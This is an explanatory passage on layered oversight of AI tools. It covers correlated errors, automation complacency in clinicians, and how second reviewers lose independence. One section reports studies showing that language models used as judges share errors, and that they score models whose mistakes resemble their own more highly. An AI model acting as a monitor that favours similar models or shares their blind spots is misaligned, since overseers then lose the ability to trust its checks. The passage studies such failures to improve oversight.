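The thin bleeds in this example are a *shared blind spot*, a kind of failure that several layers tend to miss for the same reason. The Geneva comparison of an AI tool with trainee radiologists shows signs of one. If the tool's errors had been independent of the trainees', about two bleeds would have been missed by both, but six were. The numbers are small, but the formula predicts such an excess when some bleeds are harder to see than others.

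Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight tested the independence assumption in an experiment in the 1980s. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version through a million tests. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

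### A checker with different knowledge

The last row of the table shows a way out. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods, and showed that this diversity makes it less likely that several programs fail at once. For two checkers with different knowledge, let *a(x)* and *b(x)* be their chances of missing failure *x*. Then:

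P(both miss) = (mean of *a*) × (mean of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive if the two checkers tend to find the same failures hard. If each tends to be good at what the other finds hard, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independent checkers would.

Suppose the second checker in the example misses 36.7% of the ordinary failures but only 10% of the thin bleeds. Like the first, it misses 30 of the 100 wrong outputs when working alone, and it does worse than the first on the ordinary failures, which make up three quarters of the total. But the two together miss only five. Matching that would take 16 checkers of the original kind. A hospital that compared checkers on overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer the second kind.

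A layer can therefore be valuable without understanding more than the others, as long as it understands something they don't. But not every difference helps. Downer notes that a 20-pound swan will strain any engine built for birds under four pounds, whatever the engine's design. Two radiologists trained in different countries may both struggle with a strip of blood three millimetres thick.

Giving layers different sources of information may help more. Some aircraft measure their altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so conditions that mislead one instrument may not affect the others. In a hospital, a safety officer who checks which patients came back with a bleed after their scans were read as clear has information that wasn't in the original images. Any number of radiologists could miss a bleed on an illegible scan, but the officer can still notice that the patient returned.

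### When AI systems check one another

Companies often use one language model to judge another's work, because models are cheaper and faster than people. But even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Some of this agreement probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but tempting errors are the ones that most need a second check.

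*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement in a test of legal knowledge, where models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. An oversight chain could make better use of such a model by letting one objection trigger a closer look, though this would also cause more false alarms.

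More capable models are not necessarily better at catching errors that other models miss. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain this.

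Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, close to the 0.57 for the two similar checkers in the invented example.

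Correlated errors sharply reduce the value of a large panel. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors may be defensible readings, but that would not make the nine verdicts any more independent.

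Choosing the second model from another company may do little to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three models from Google. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge. Shared training, overly literal reading and unstated marking conventions could all have contributed, but the data could not separate their effects.

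Even a real drop in correlation may not help much, because accuracy matters too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim. If their individual error rates on false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, it equals:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

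Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. If a checker makes different errors but also more of them, the extra errors can cancel out the benefit.

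Hossain and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones. On one benchmark, this doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On a second benchmark, the 11-model panel was more accurate, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

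*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that testing checkers in pairs is not enough to reveal a blind spot shared by three or more. Suppose there are four failures and three checkers. Anna misses failures 1 and 2, Ben misses 1 and 3, and Carla misses 1 and 4. Each checker misses half the failures, each pair has one miss in common, and all three miss failure 1. If Carla missed 2 and 3 instead, each checker would still miss half and each pair would still share one miss, but no failure would escape all three. The only way to tell the two situations apart is to test the whole group on the same cases. In the paper's group tests of language models, every model failed the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics benchmark, but none of 130 graduate-level science questions was missed by all 52 models tested.

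Such a test requires correct answers, which overseers often lack. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about a claim and its opposite. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them, and an overseer can see this without knowing arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so this check misses the error. To catch it, an overseer needs some evidence about the right answer that doesn't come from either model.

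## Automation complacency: what operators must know to notice errors

An operator can check an AI tool's output by examining the case directly. A radiologist who reads the whole scan carefully may find a bleed even if the tool didn't flag it. But people tend to look less carefully once a tool has been right many times in a row, so an operator may have the necessary skill but not use it.

### Complacency and bias

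*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its real reliability warrants. It differs from automation bias, which is the habit of deferring to the system when making a decision. A radiologist who skims unflagged scans may be complacent even on a night when the tool makes no mistakes. A radiologist who carefully studies a flagged spot and suspects calcium, but still reports a bleed because of the flag, shows automation bias.

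Automation bias can lead to an *omission error*, in which the operator overlooks a problem because the system gave no prompt, or a *commission error*, in which the operator acts on a wrong prompt. A radiologist makes an omission error by missing a thin bleed that the tool didn't flag, and a commission error by reporting a flagged calcium deposit as blood. Professional pilots have made both kinds of error in flight simulators. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion essay, pilots made errors about 55% of the time when they could have checked the information they needed.

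How much checking a tool warrants can partly be calculated. Suppose that reading a scan carefully when the tool hasn't flagged it takes five extra minutes, and that a hospital is willing to spend up to 100 hours of radiologists' time to prevent one serious bleed from going unnoticed. Careful reading is then worthwhile if it would reveal a serious bleed in more than one in 1,200 unflagged scans. A radiologist who skims is complacent if the true figure is one in 500, but is using time reasonably if it is one in 5,000.

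Radiologists need someone else to tell them the tool's error rate, because they can't work out from their own experience which of these situations they are in. If one in 500 unflagged scans contains a bleed, more than half of radiologists would have no such scan among their first 300 unflagged scans, and any who skimmed past a bleed might never find out.

### Attention moves to other work

Even an operator who knows the error rate may check too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays the central role in both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Operators shift their attention to the manual tasks because neglecting those usually causes trouble straight away, while neglecting reliable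 automation usually causes none. Each hour without a problem makes this seem more sensible, so operators are attending to other work when the automation fails.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also found that automation bias occurred in teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. These findings count against treating complacency as a character flaw. If a hospital replaced a complacent radiologist with a conscientious one but kept the same queue of scans and the same interruptions from phone calls, it could expect the problem to return.

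Directing attention to what the tool flags is also part of what makes a good tool useful. Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they read breast images. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged, spent less on the rest of the breast, and were more accurate overall. But this shift in attention puts patients at risk when their cancer lies in an area the tool didn't flag.

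People can look in the right place and still miss an error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found signs that people make commission errors in several ways. Some skip part of the cross-checking. Others see information that contradicts the system and dismiss it, or look at it without taking it in. A hospital's computer can record that a radiologist opened and scrolled through every image, but that record would reveal only some of the skipped checks and none of the other lapses.

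### Hearing about failures and seeing them

Telling operators that a system can fail is the easiest remedy for complacency, and most users of AI have had such a warning. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people about failures with letting them experience some. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur.

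Participants who had experienced the missing alarms later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as the other group did, and made as many commission errors. Learning that the alarm could miss a fault did not make them more wary that the aid might misdiagnose one.

A companion experiment, also with 24 participants, examined wrong diagnoses by the aid. The researchers measured complacency directly, by how much of the relevant information people looked up before accepting the aid's advice, and many looked up too little. Those who followed a false recommendation tended to be the most complacent, although not every complacent person followed one. Exposure to failures during training made people check significantly more but did not eliminate complacency. Both experiments were small, and neither shows how long the training's effect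 lasts.

These results are compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about instructions. Experiencing a system's failure seems to change where people look more than a warning does. Manzey and colleagues found in 2012 that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes did. But the effect appears to be specific to the type of failure, so a hospital that showed its radiologists only false flags on calcium might do little to prepare them for abnormalities the system fails to flag.

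### When the advice is wrong and when it is absent

Wrong advice and missing advice also do different amounts of damage. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave people a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then, without warning, gave either wrong advice or none. A control group never had an aid.

While the aid worked, its users were faster and more accurate than the control group and had a lower workload. They took longer and became somewhat less accurate when the advice disappeared, and their accuracy fell much further when it was wrong. Wickens and colleagues recommend that decision aids flag low confidence so that users know when to rely on themselves.

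A bleed-detection tool does at least as much harm through the bleeds it misses as through its false flags. The participants whose aid stopped giving advice could see that they no longer had its help. A radiologist looking at an unflagged scan gets no such signal, so if the tool has missed a bleed, the missing flag is in effect wrong advice. A missing flag can also mean that the software never processed the scan. A hospital could remove this ambiguity by marking every scan the tool has finished analysing.

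### Knowing which cases to distrust

Knowing where a system fails should be more useful than knowing only that it fails, because an operator can't give every case extra attention. A radiologist who knows that the Geneva tool often fails on bleeds beneath the brain's outer membrane can spend the extra five minutes on elderly patients who have fallen, instead of spreading them over the whole night's cases.

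The closest experimental support comes from the apartment-pricing study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Seeing the model's formula no longer did harm when people also received a timely warning that the particular apartment they were pricing was unusual.

General suspicion of an AI system is a poor substitute for the knowledge operators need to notice its errors. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that in roughly three quarters of studies on the subject, people overrode algorithmic advice even after hearing that it was more accurate than they were. Highly trained experts did so most often. A hospital that frightens its radiologists with stories of AI errors may only replace commission errors (following wrong advice) with false alarms.

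A list of known weaknesses carries a risk, because radiologists who pay more attention to thin bleeds have less for other findings. If learning is as specific as it was in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, radiologists will also be unprepared for any weakness that is not on the list. People who see many cases with confirmed diagnoses have to compile the list and revise it whenever the tool changes. Operators need to know what is on the list, but not how to compile it.

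### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists have years of training in the task itself, so they ought to be better protected than volunteers in a simulated factory. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers supplied correct categories for the first ten mammograms and deliberately wrong ones for 12 of the other 40.

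| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still gave the wrong category more than half the time. They resisted suggestions that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was better than the inexperienced readers did, scoring 1.2 compared with 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards such suggestions.

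Because the researchers simulated the AI system, they could decide when it would be wrong and show every reader the same errors. A real tool might have made too few errors to study. But the study does not show how often a real tool would mislead radiologists, or whether its errors would be as believable. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which would be an unacceptably high error rate for a commercial product. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers also acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. The two columns in the table refer to different mammograms, so some of the gap could reflect harder cases.

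In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme read the same cases first without AI and later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and the tool was a commercial product whose errors were real. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results, published in July 2026. On the 14 cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at those images slightly less intently, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

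The tool's false marks had no such effect. For healthy breasts that the tool wrongly marked, readers correctly decided against recalling the woman in 39% of readings with AI and 21% without it.

These results call for some caution because everyone read without AI first and with it six weeks later. Readers could simply have become less inclined to recall women by the second round. That would also have led them to find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms, which is the pattern in both sets of cases. The changes in eye movement suggest reduced scrutiny, but they are small. Two thirds of the test cases contained cancer, compared with well under one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

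Experience protected readers from false marks in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the walls of arteries. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% either way. With about three readers at each experience level, the exact figures mean little, but they fit the idea that experts are better at checking the AI's marks than at noticing aneurysms it failed to mark.

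*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) reports a randomised experiment that separates task knowledge from the difficulty of the cases. Twenty trainee radiologists read 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a badly wrong estimate, and each trainee saw only one version. Among trainees in their first three years, wrong estimates cut the share of correct decisions about what to do next from 77.3% to 45.3%. Among those in their fourth or fifth year, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, it fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

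The advanced trainees evidently recognised the bad estimates. Their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, whereas the early trainees' fell only from 4 to 3. But the errors were large, with a median discrepancy of 41 percentage points, and the written reports described the relevant findings, so nobody had to find them in an image. Knowing the task seems to protect people well against AI errors when the evidence is in front of them, but less well when they first have to search for it.

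### Does training in AI help?

Doctors may need to learn about AI as well as medicine. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

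The doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained flawed recommendations. If the flawed recommendations did harm only in those three, the loss there was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the model.

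The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to automation complacency. The training may still have helped, since every participant had taken the course and doctors without it might have done worse. The course was also fairly general. It taught doctors that language models make mistakes and how to look for them, which is closer to a warning than to the experience of being misled by a particular kind of mistake.

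Errors planted by researchers may be more or less tempting to accept than real ones. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, instead used a working AI assistant that made its own mistakes. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They could see the assistant's suggestions in about half of these, chosen at random. In the rest, the assistant ran but its suggestions were hidden.

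When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Much of the agreement therefore arose because the same misleading symptoms led both the doctor and the software to the wrong diagnosis. The remaining 17 points could be automation bias or chance, as the difference was not statistically significant. If the experiment had counted only how often doctors agreed with the wrong suggestion, all of that agreement would have appeared to come from the AI's influence.

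Seeing the suggestions also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The company that sells the assistant employs at least one of the study's authors, and the doctors without it had no reference works to consult, so the comparison favors the product. But independent evidence from real patients also suggests that the benefits of a good tool can outweigh the harm from complacency. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, which suggests that radiologists were not overlooking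 many cancers that the tool failed to mark.

*Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which automated readings of heart recordings wrongly indicated atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

The point at which operators see an AI's output may matter as much as their training. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Radiologists see a flag in their worklist before they open the scan. Hiding the flag until the radiologist has made a first judgement would keep that judgement independent, but the tool could then no longer move urgent scans to the front of the queue, which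 is one of its main uses.

### Losing the skill that oversight needs

All these remedies depend on the operator still being able to do the task. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that ability declines over time. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which people keep by using it, but the system now does the routine work on which operators used to practise. As the automation improves, operators practise less and the cases that reach them get harder. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

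The World Economic Forum essay applies the same argument to AI. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, instead of writing them, may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The argument is plausible, but the essay includes no measurements of lawyers' skill before and after such a period.

Colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, provides some evidence that routine use of AI may weaken people's performance without it. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark them on the screen. Sánchez reports that after one group of doctors began using such a tool routinely, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs confirmation, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison, and the patients or the workload may have changed.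 Even if the tool caused the drop, the doctors may still have known how to recognise an adenoma but become used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

In a separate randomised trial, AI support raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital's results could therefore improve while its doctors became worse at overseeing the tool. Suppose a tool finds 80 of 100 adenomas and a doctor finds half of the 20 it misses, for a total of 90. If the doctor's skill declines and she finds only 40% of those 20, the total falls to 88. A manager watching the total would hardly notice the change, but the doctor now catches a fifth fewer of the tool's failures. The loss would become obvious only when the tool was out of service. To detect it sooner, the hospital has to measure how well doctors perform without the tool, as Sánchez recommends.

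The World Economic Forum essay proposes regular work without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. In medicine, this would deprive some patients of a tool that helps. Radiologists could instead practise on old scans with known diagnoses, which takes working time but puts no patient at risk. The hospital could include scans on which the tool actually failed and show its output after the radiologist answers. The same session would then maintain the radiologist's skill and give direct experience of the tool's failures.

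Refresher sessions can't restore a skill that someone never had. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the trainees who resisted wrong estimates had already spent time learning to read breast images. Trainees who learn with the tool from their first day may reach the same seniority with less of the knowledge that helped earlier trainees resist wrong estimates.

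## Second reviewers: how much to know about the first verdict

When a radiologist skims an unflagged scan and misses a bleed, a second reader may still find it. But people who know someone else is checking the same work may look less carefully, and a reviewer who knows the first verdict may simply repeat it.

### Sharing a task

In *parallel redundancy*, two people check the same work at the same time, like two pilots monitoring an autopilot. In *sequential redundancy*, one checks after the other, as when a nurse recalculates a drug dose that a colleague has worked out. Despite the names, both count as parallel checks, because either person can catch a failure alone. A sequential check is a *blinded review* if the second checker does not see the first checker's verdict, and nonblinded if they do.

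*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task because others share it. People clap more quietly and pull a rope less hard in a group than alone. They loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their own work only duplicates someone else's. A second check can easily meet all three conditions. Working with others can also increase effort, since some people try to outdo a partner or make up for a weak one.

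### Two people watching at once

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews in a simple flight simulation. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Reliable gauges and a map showed the correct information each time. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member did not significantly change either number.

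Participants whose training explained these two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Skitka did not measure how often each person looked at the gauges, so the crews may have loafed or may have been too busy, since the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve.

Later experiments in Berlin measured how much people checked. In one, reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant, and one of their three tasks was to verify an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some worked alone. Others believed that the person beside them was verifying the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result counted. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully verified an average of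 112, and people with a partner verified 85. The two partners together covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested the expectation of individual feedback as a remedy. People who shared the monitoring and expected no such feedback found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Pairs who expected to hear afterwards how each of them had performed checked about as much as people working alone, and together they found more failures.

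A second person can still help despite a 25% loss. If someone working alone finds 40% of failures and sharing the task lowers this to 30%, two people who miss failures independently will together find 51%. But if someone working alone finds 90%, the same loss leaves each partner with 67.5% and the pair with 89.4%. Loafing is most likely to cancel the benefit of a second person when individuals already do well. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, calculated that if each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, a crew of two or three still does better than a single operator, but a larger crew eventually does worse.

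### Blinded and nonblinded inspectors

In a sequential check, an organisation can choose how much the second reviewer knows about the first verdict. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this choice with a task that imitated mammogram reading. Participants searched 320 grainy, blurred images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. They used the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time, which made it possible to record where they looked and for how long. One image in ten contained a target, and a coloured frame was used to make participants hurry.

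In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone, 20 believed they were the first of two inspectors, and 20 believed they were the second. No real pairs worked together, and Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors afterwards.

In the blinded experiment, neither inspector reduced their effort. All three groups searched 87–90% of the image area, and their search times did not differ significantly. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Pairs also raised more false alarms (marks where there was no E), 3.0 over the whole session compared with 1.6.

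In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were made by a script. The script marked every target correctly in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter.

| Nonblinded experiment | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search time per image (seconds) | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
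| False alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Targets found in the last quarter (of 9) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors. They did not spend significantly less than people working alone, so by the strict definition they did not loaf. Part of the gap arose because first inspectors, who knew that a partner would see their marks, tended to search for longer. Second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than either other group. When the first inspectors' marks stopped, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone.

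In the last quarter, pairs found 67% of the targets in the nonblinded experiment and 70% in the blinded one, so Cymek considers neither approach clearly better, but groups of 20 could reveal only large differences. Because the scripted partner never marked anything wrongly, the experiment could not show whether second inspectors would remove a colleague's false alarms, which is one of the main reasons for letting them see the first verdict.

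Loafing was much clearer in an earlier pair of experiments by Cymek and Manzey, in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a highly reliable partner's verdicts checked far less and missed more defects, but those who didn't see the verdicts did neither. Cymek also describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, in which people who reviewed a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

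Hospitals combine the conditions that produced loafing in these experiments: the first reviewer is usually right, and the second has other work waiting. Evidence from real screening is consistent with this but weaker. In a Dutch breast-screening programme, blinded second readings found marginally more cancers than nonblinded ones but also produced slightly more false alarms.

### Inspecting after a robot

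When a hospital uses an AI tool, the radiologist on duty is already a second checker. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a similar arrangement with 42 students who looked for defects in images of circuit boards. A robot arm appeared to inspect the boards, but the researchers supplied its marks. They marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and left out five in the last quarter.

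Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2, so the first group missed about twice as many. Yet both groups spent the same time on the images, uncovered the same amount of each board and felt equally responsible for the task. The researchers suspect that the students who worked after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed.

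This could be social loafing or automation complacency, which operators show even when they don't feel they have a teammate. The experiment can't separate the two because the people working alone saw no marks.

### Double-checking medicines

Nurses in many hospitals must have a colleague check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses carried out over 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. Usually the first nurse *primed* the second by sharing information that the second was supposed to verify.

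Primed double-checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each took 6.4 minutes, which Westbrook and colleagues calculate as 107 hours per thousand doses. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, errors were less common and less serious when nurses double-checked a drug voluntarily. This may mean that a check works better when people see a reason for it, but nurses who volunteer may also already be more careful or less rushed.

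The study included too few independent checks to show much about whether they work, but it does show how easily a rule requiring them can produce checks that aren't independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of an available colleague all hindered double-checking. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation. Signatures from both nurses prove that both took part, but not that the second worked anything out.

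### What a reviewer gains and loses

A senior radiologist who re-reads a scan has good reasons to want the first report. She may learn from it that a bright strip looked the same on last year's scan, or that the patient moved. She can also use it to find a doubtful spot and save time on the rest. But the report also contains a conclusion, and once she has read "no bleed" she can no longer find out what she would have concluded on her own.

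Suppose the first radiologist misses 30 of 100 bleeds, and the senior radiologist would catch 21 of those 30 in a blinded review. If she instead reads the first report and defers to it on a third of those 21, she catches only 14, and the pair's total falls from 91 to 84. The two radiologists would also disagree less often, so a hospital that took agreement as a sign of quality would think its readings had improved.

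The first verdict is evidence, and a reviewer who had to settle the diagnosis alone should use it. But the hospital already has that verdict. If it influences the reviewer's own verdict and the hospital treats the two as independent, the hospital counts the same evidence twice.

Hiding the first radiologist's report from the second may not be enough. If both saw that the AI tool hadn't flagged the scan before they read it, this could have misled them in the same way. To get an independent judgement of the first radiologist and the tool together, the hospital has to hide the tool's output from the second radiologist too.

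### Three ways to keep a second check independent

One solution is for second reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the first verdict. The senior radiologist writes down her diagnosis, opens the first report and the tool's output, then either changes her mind or asks a third reader to settle the disagreement. This preserves her independent judgement and still gives her the information in the first report, provided that the hospital keeps her original diagnosis on record. Otherwise it can't tell how often reviewers back down when they were right. Zhao and colleagues recommend the same order for nurses, who should finish their own check before seeing a colleague's. The method requires a full second reading of every case under review. None of the experiments above tested this order directly, although the blinded inspectors' steady effort is encouraging.

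A hospital can also give the second reviewer the evidence without the conclusion. The reviewer would receive the patient's symptoms and earlier scans, but not the report or the flag. A nurse would receive the prescription and the vial and work out the dose, instead of being handed a syringe and asked whether it contains five milligrams. This suits cases that a reviewer can't judge without background. But the background can still reveal the conclusion. A note that the patient is going to surgery shows what the first doctor decided, and a mark around a suspicious spot is both evidence and conclusion. The choice of cases can also reveal the verdict, unless the hospital mixes disputed scans with routine ones.

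Making individual results visible addresses reviewers' effort rather than the information they have. It restored the advantage of pairs in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, where expecting feedback was enough. But in an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

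Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. Airport security services solve this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and checking who catches them. A hospital could use old scans with confirmed diagnoses. It would have to score false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer judged only on misses could improve her score by objecting to everything.

These remedies address different problems, so a hospital may need more than one. Blinding protects a conscientious reviewer from a persuasive first report, which feedback can't do, but it doesn't help with a reviewer who doesn't care about the result. Blinding is well worth the extra time when the hospital re-reads a small sample of cases to measure its error rate. A reviewer giving an urgent second opinion may immediately need everything the first doctor knows.

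### When everyone leaves it to someone else

A related problem is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people who would act on a danger if they were alone may fail to act when others could. For example, a radiologist may see a problem but assume the safety officer will deal with it. A radiologist who loafs, by contrast, looks less carefully and may never see the problem.

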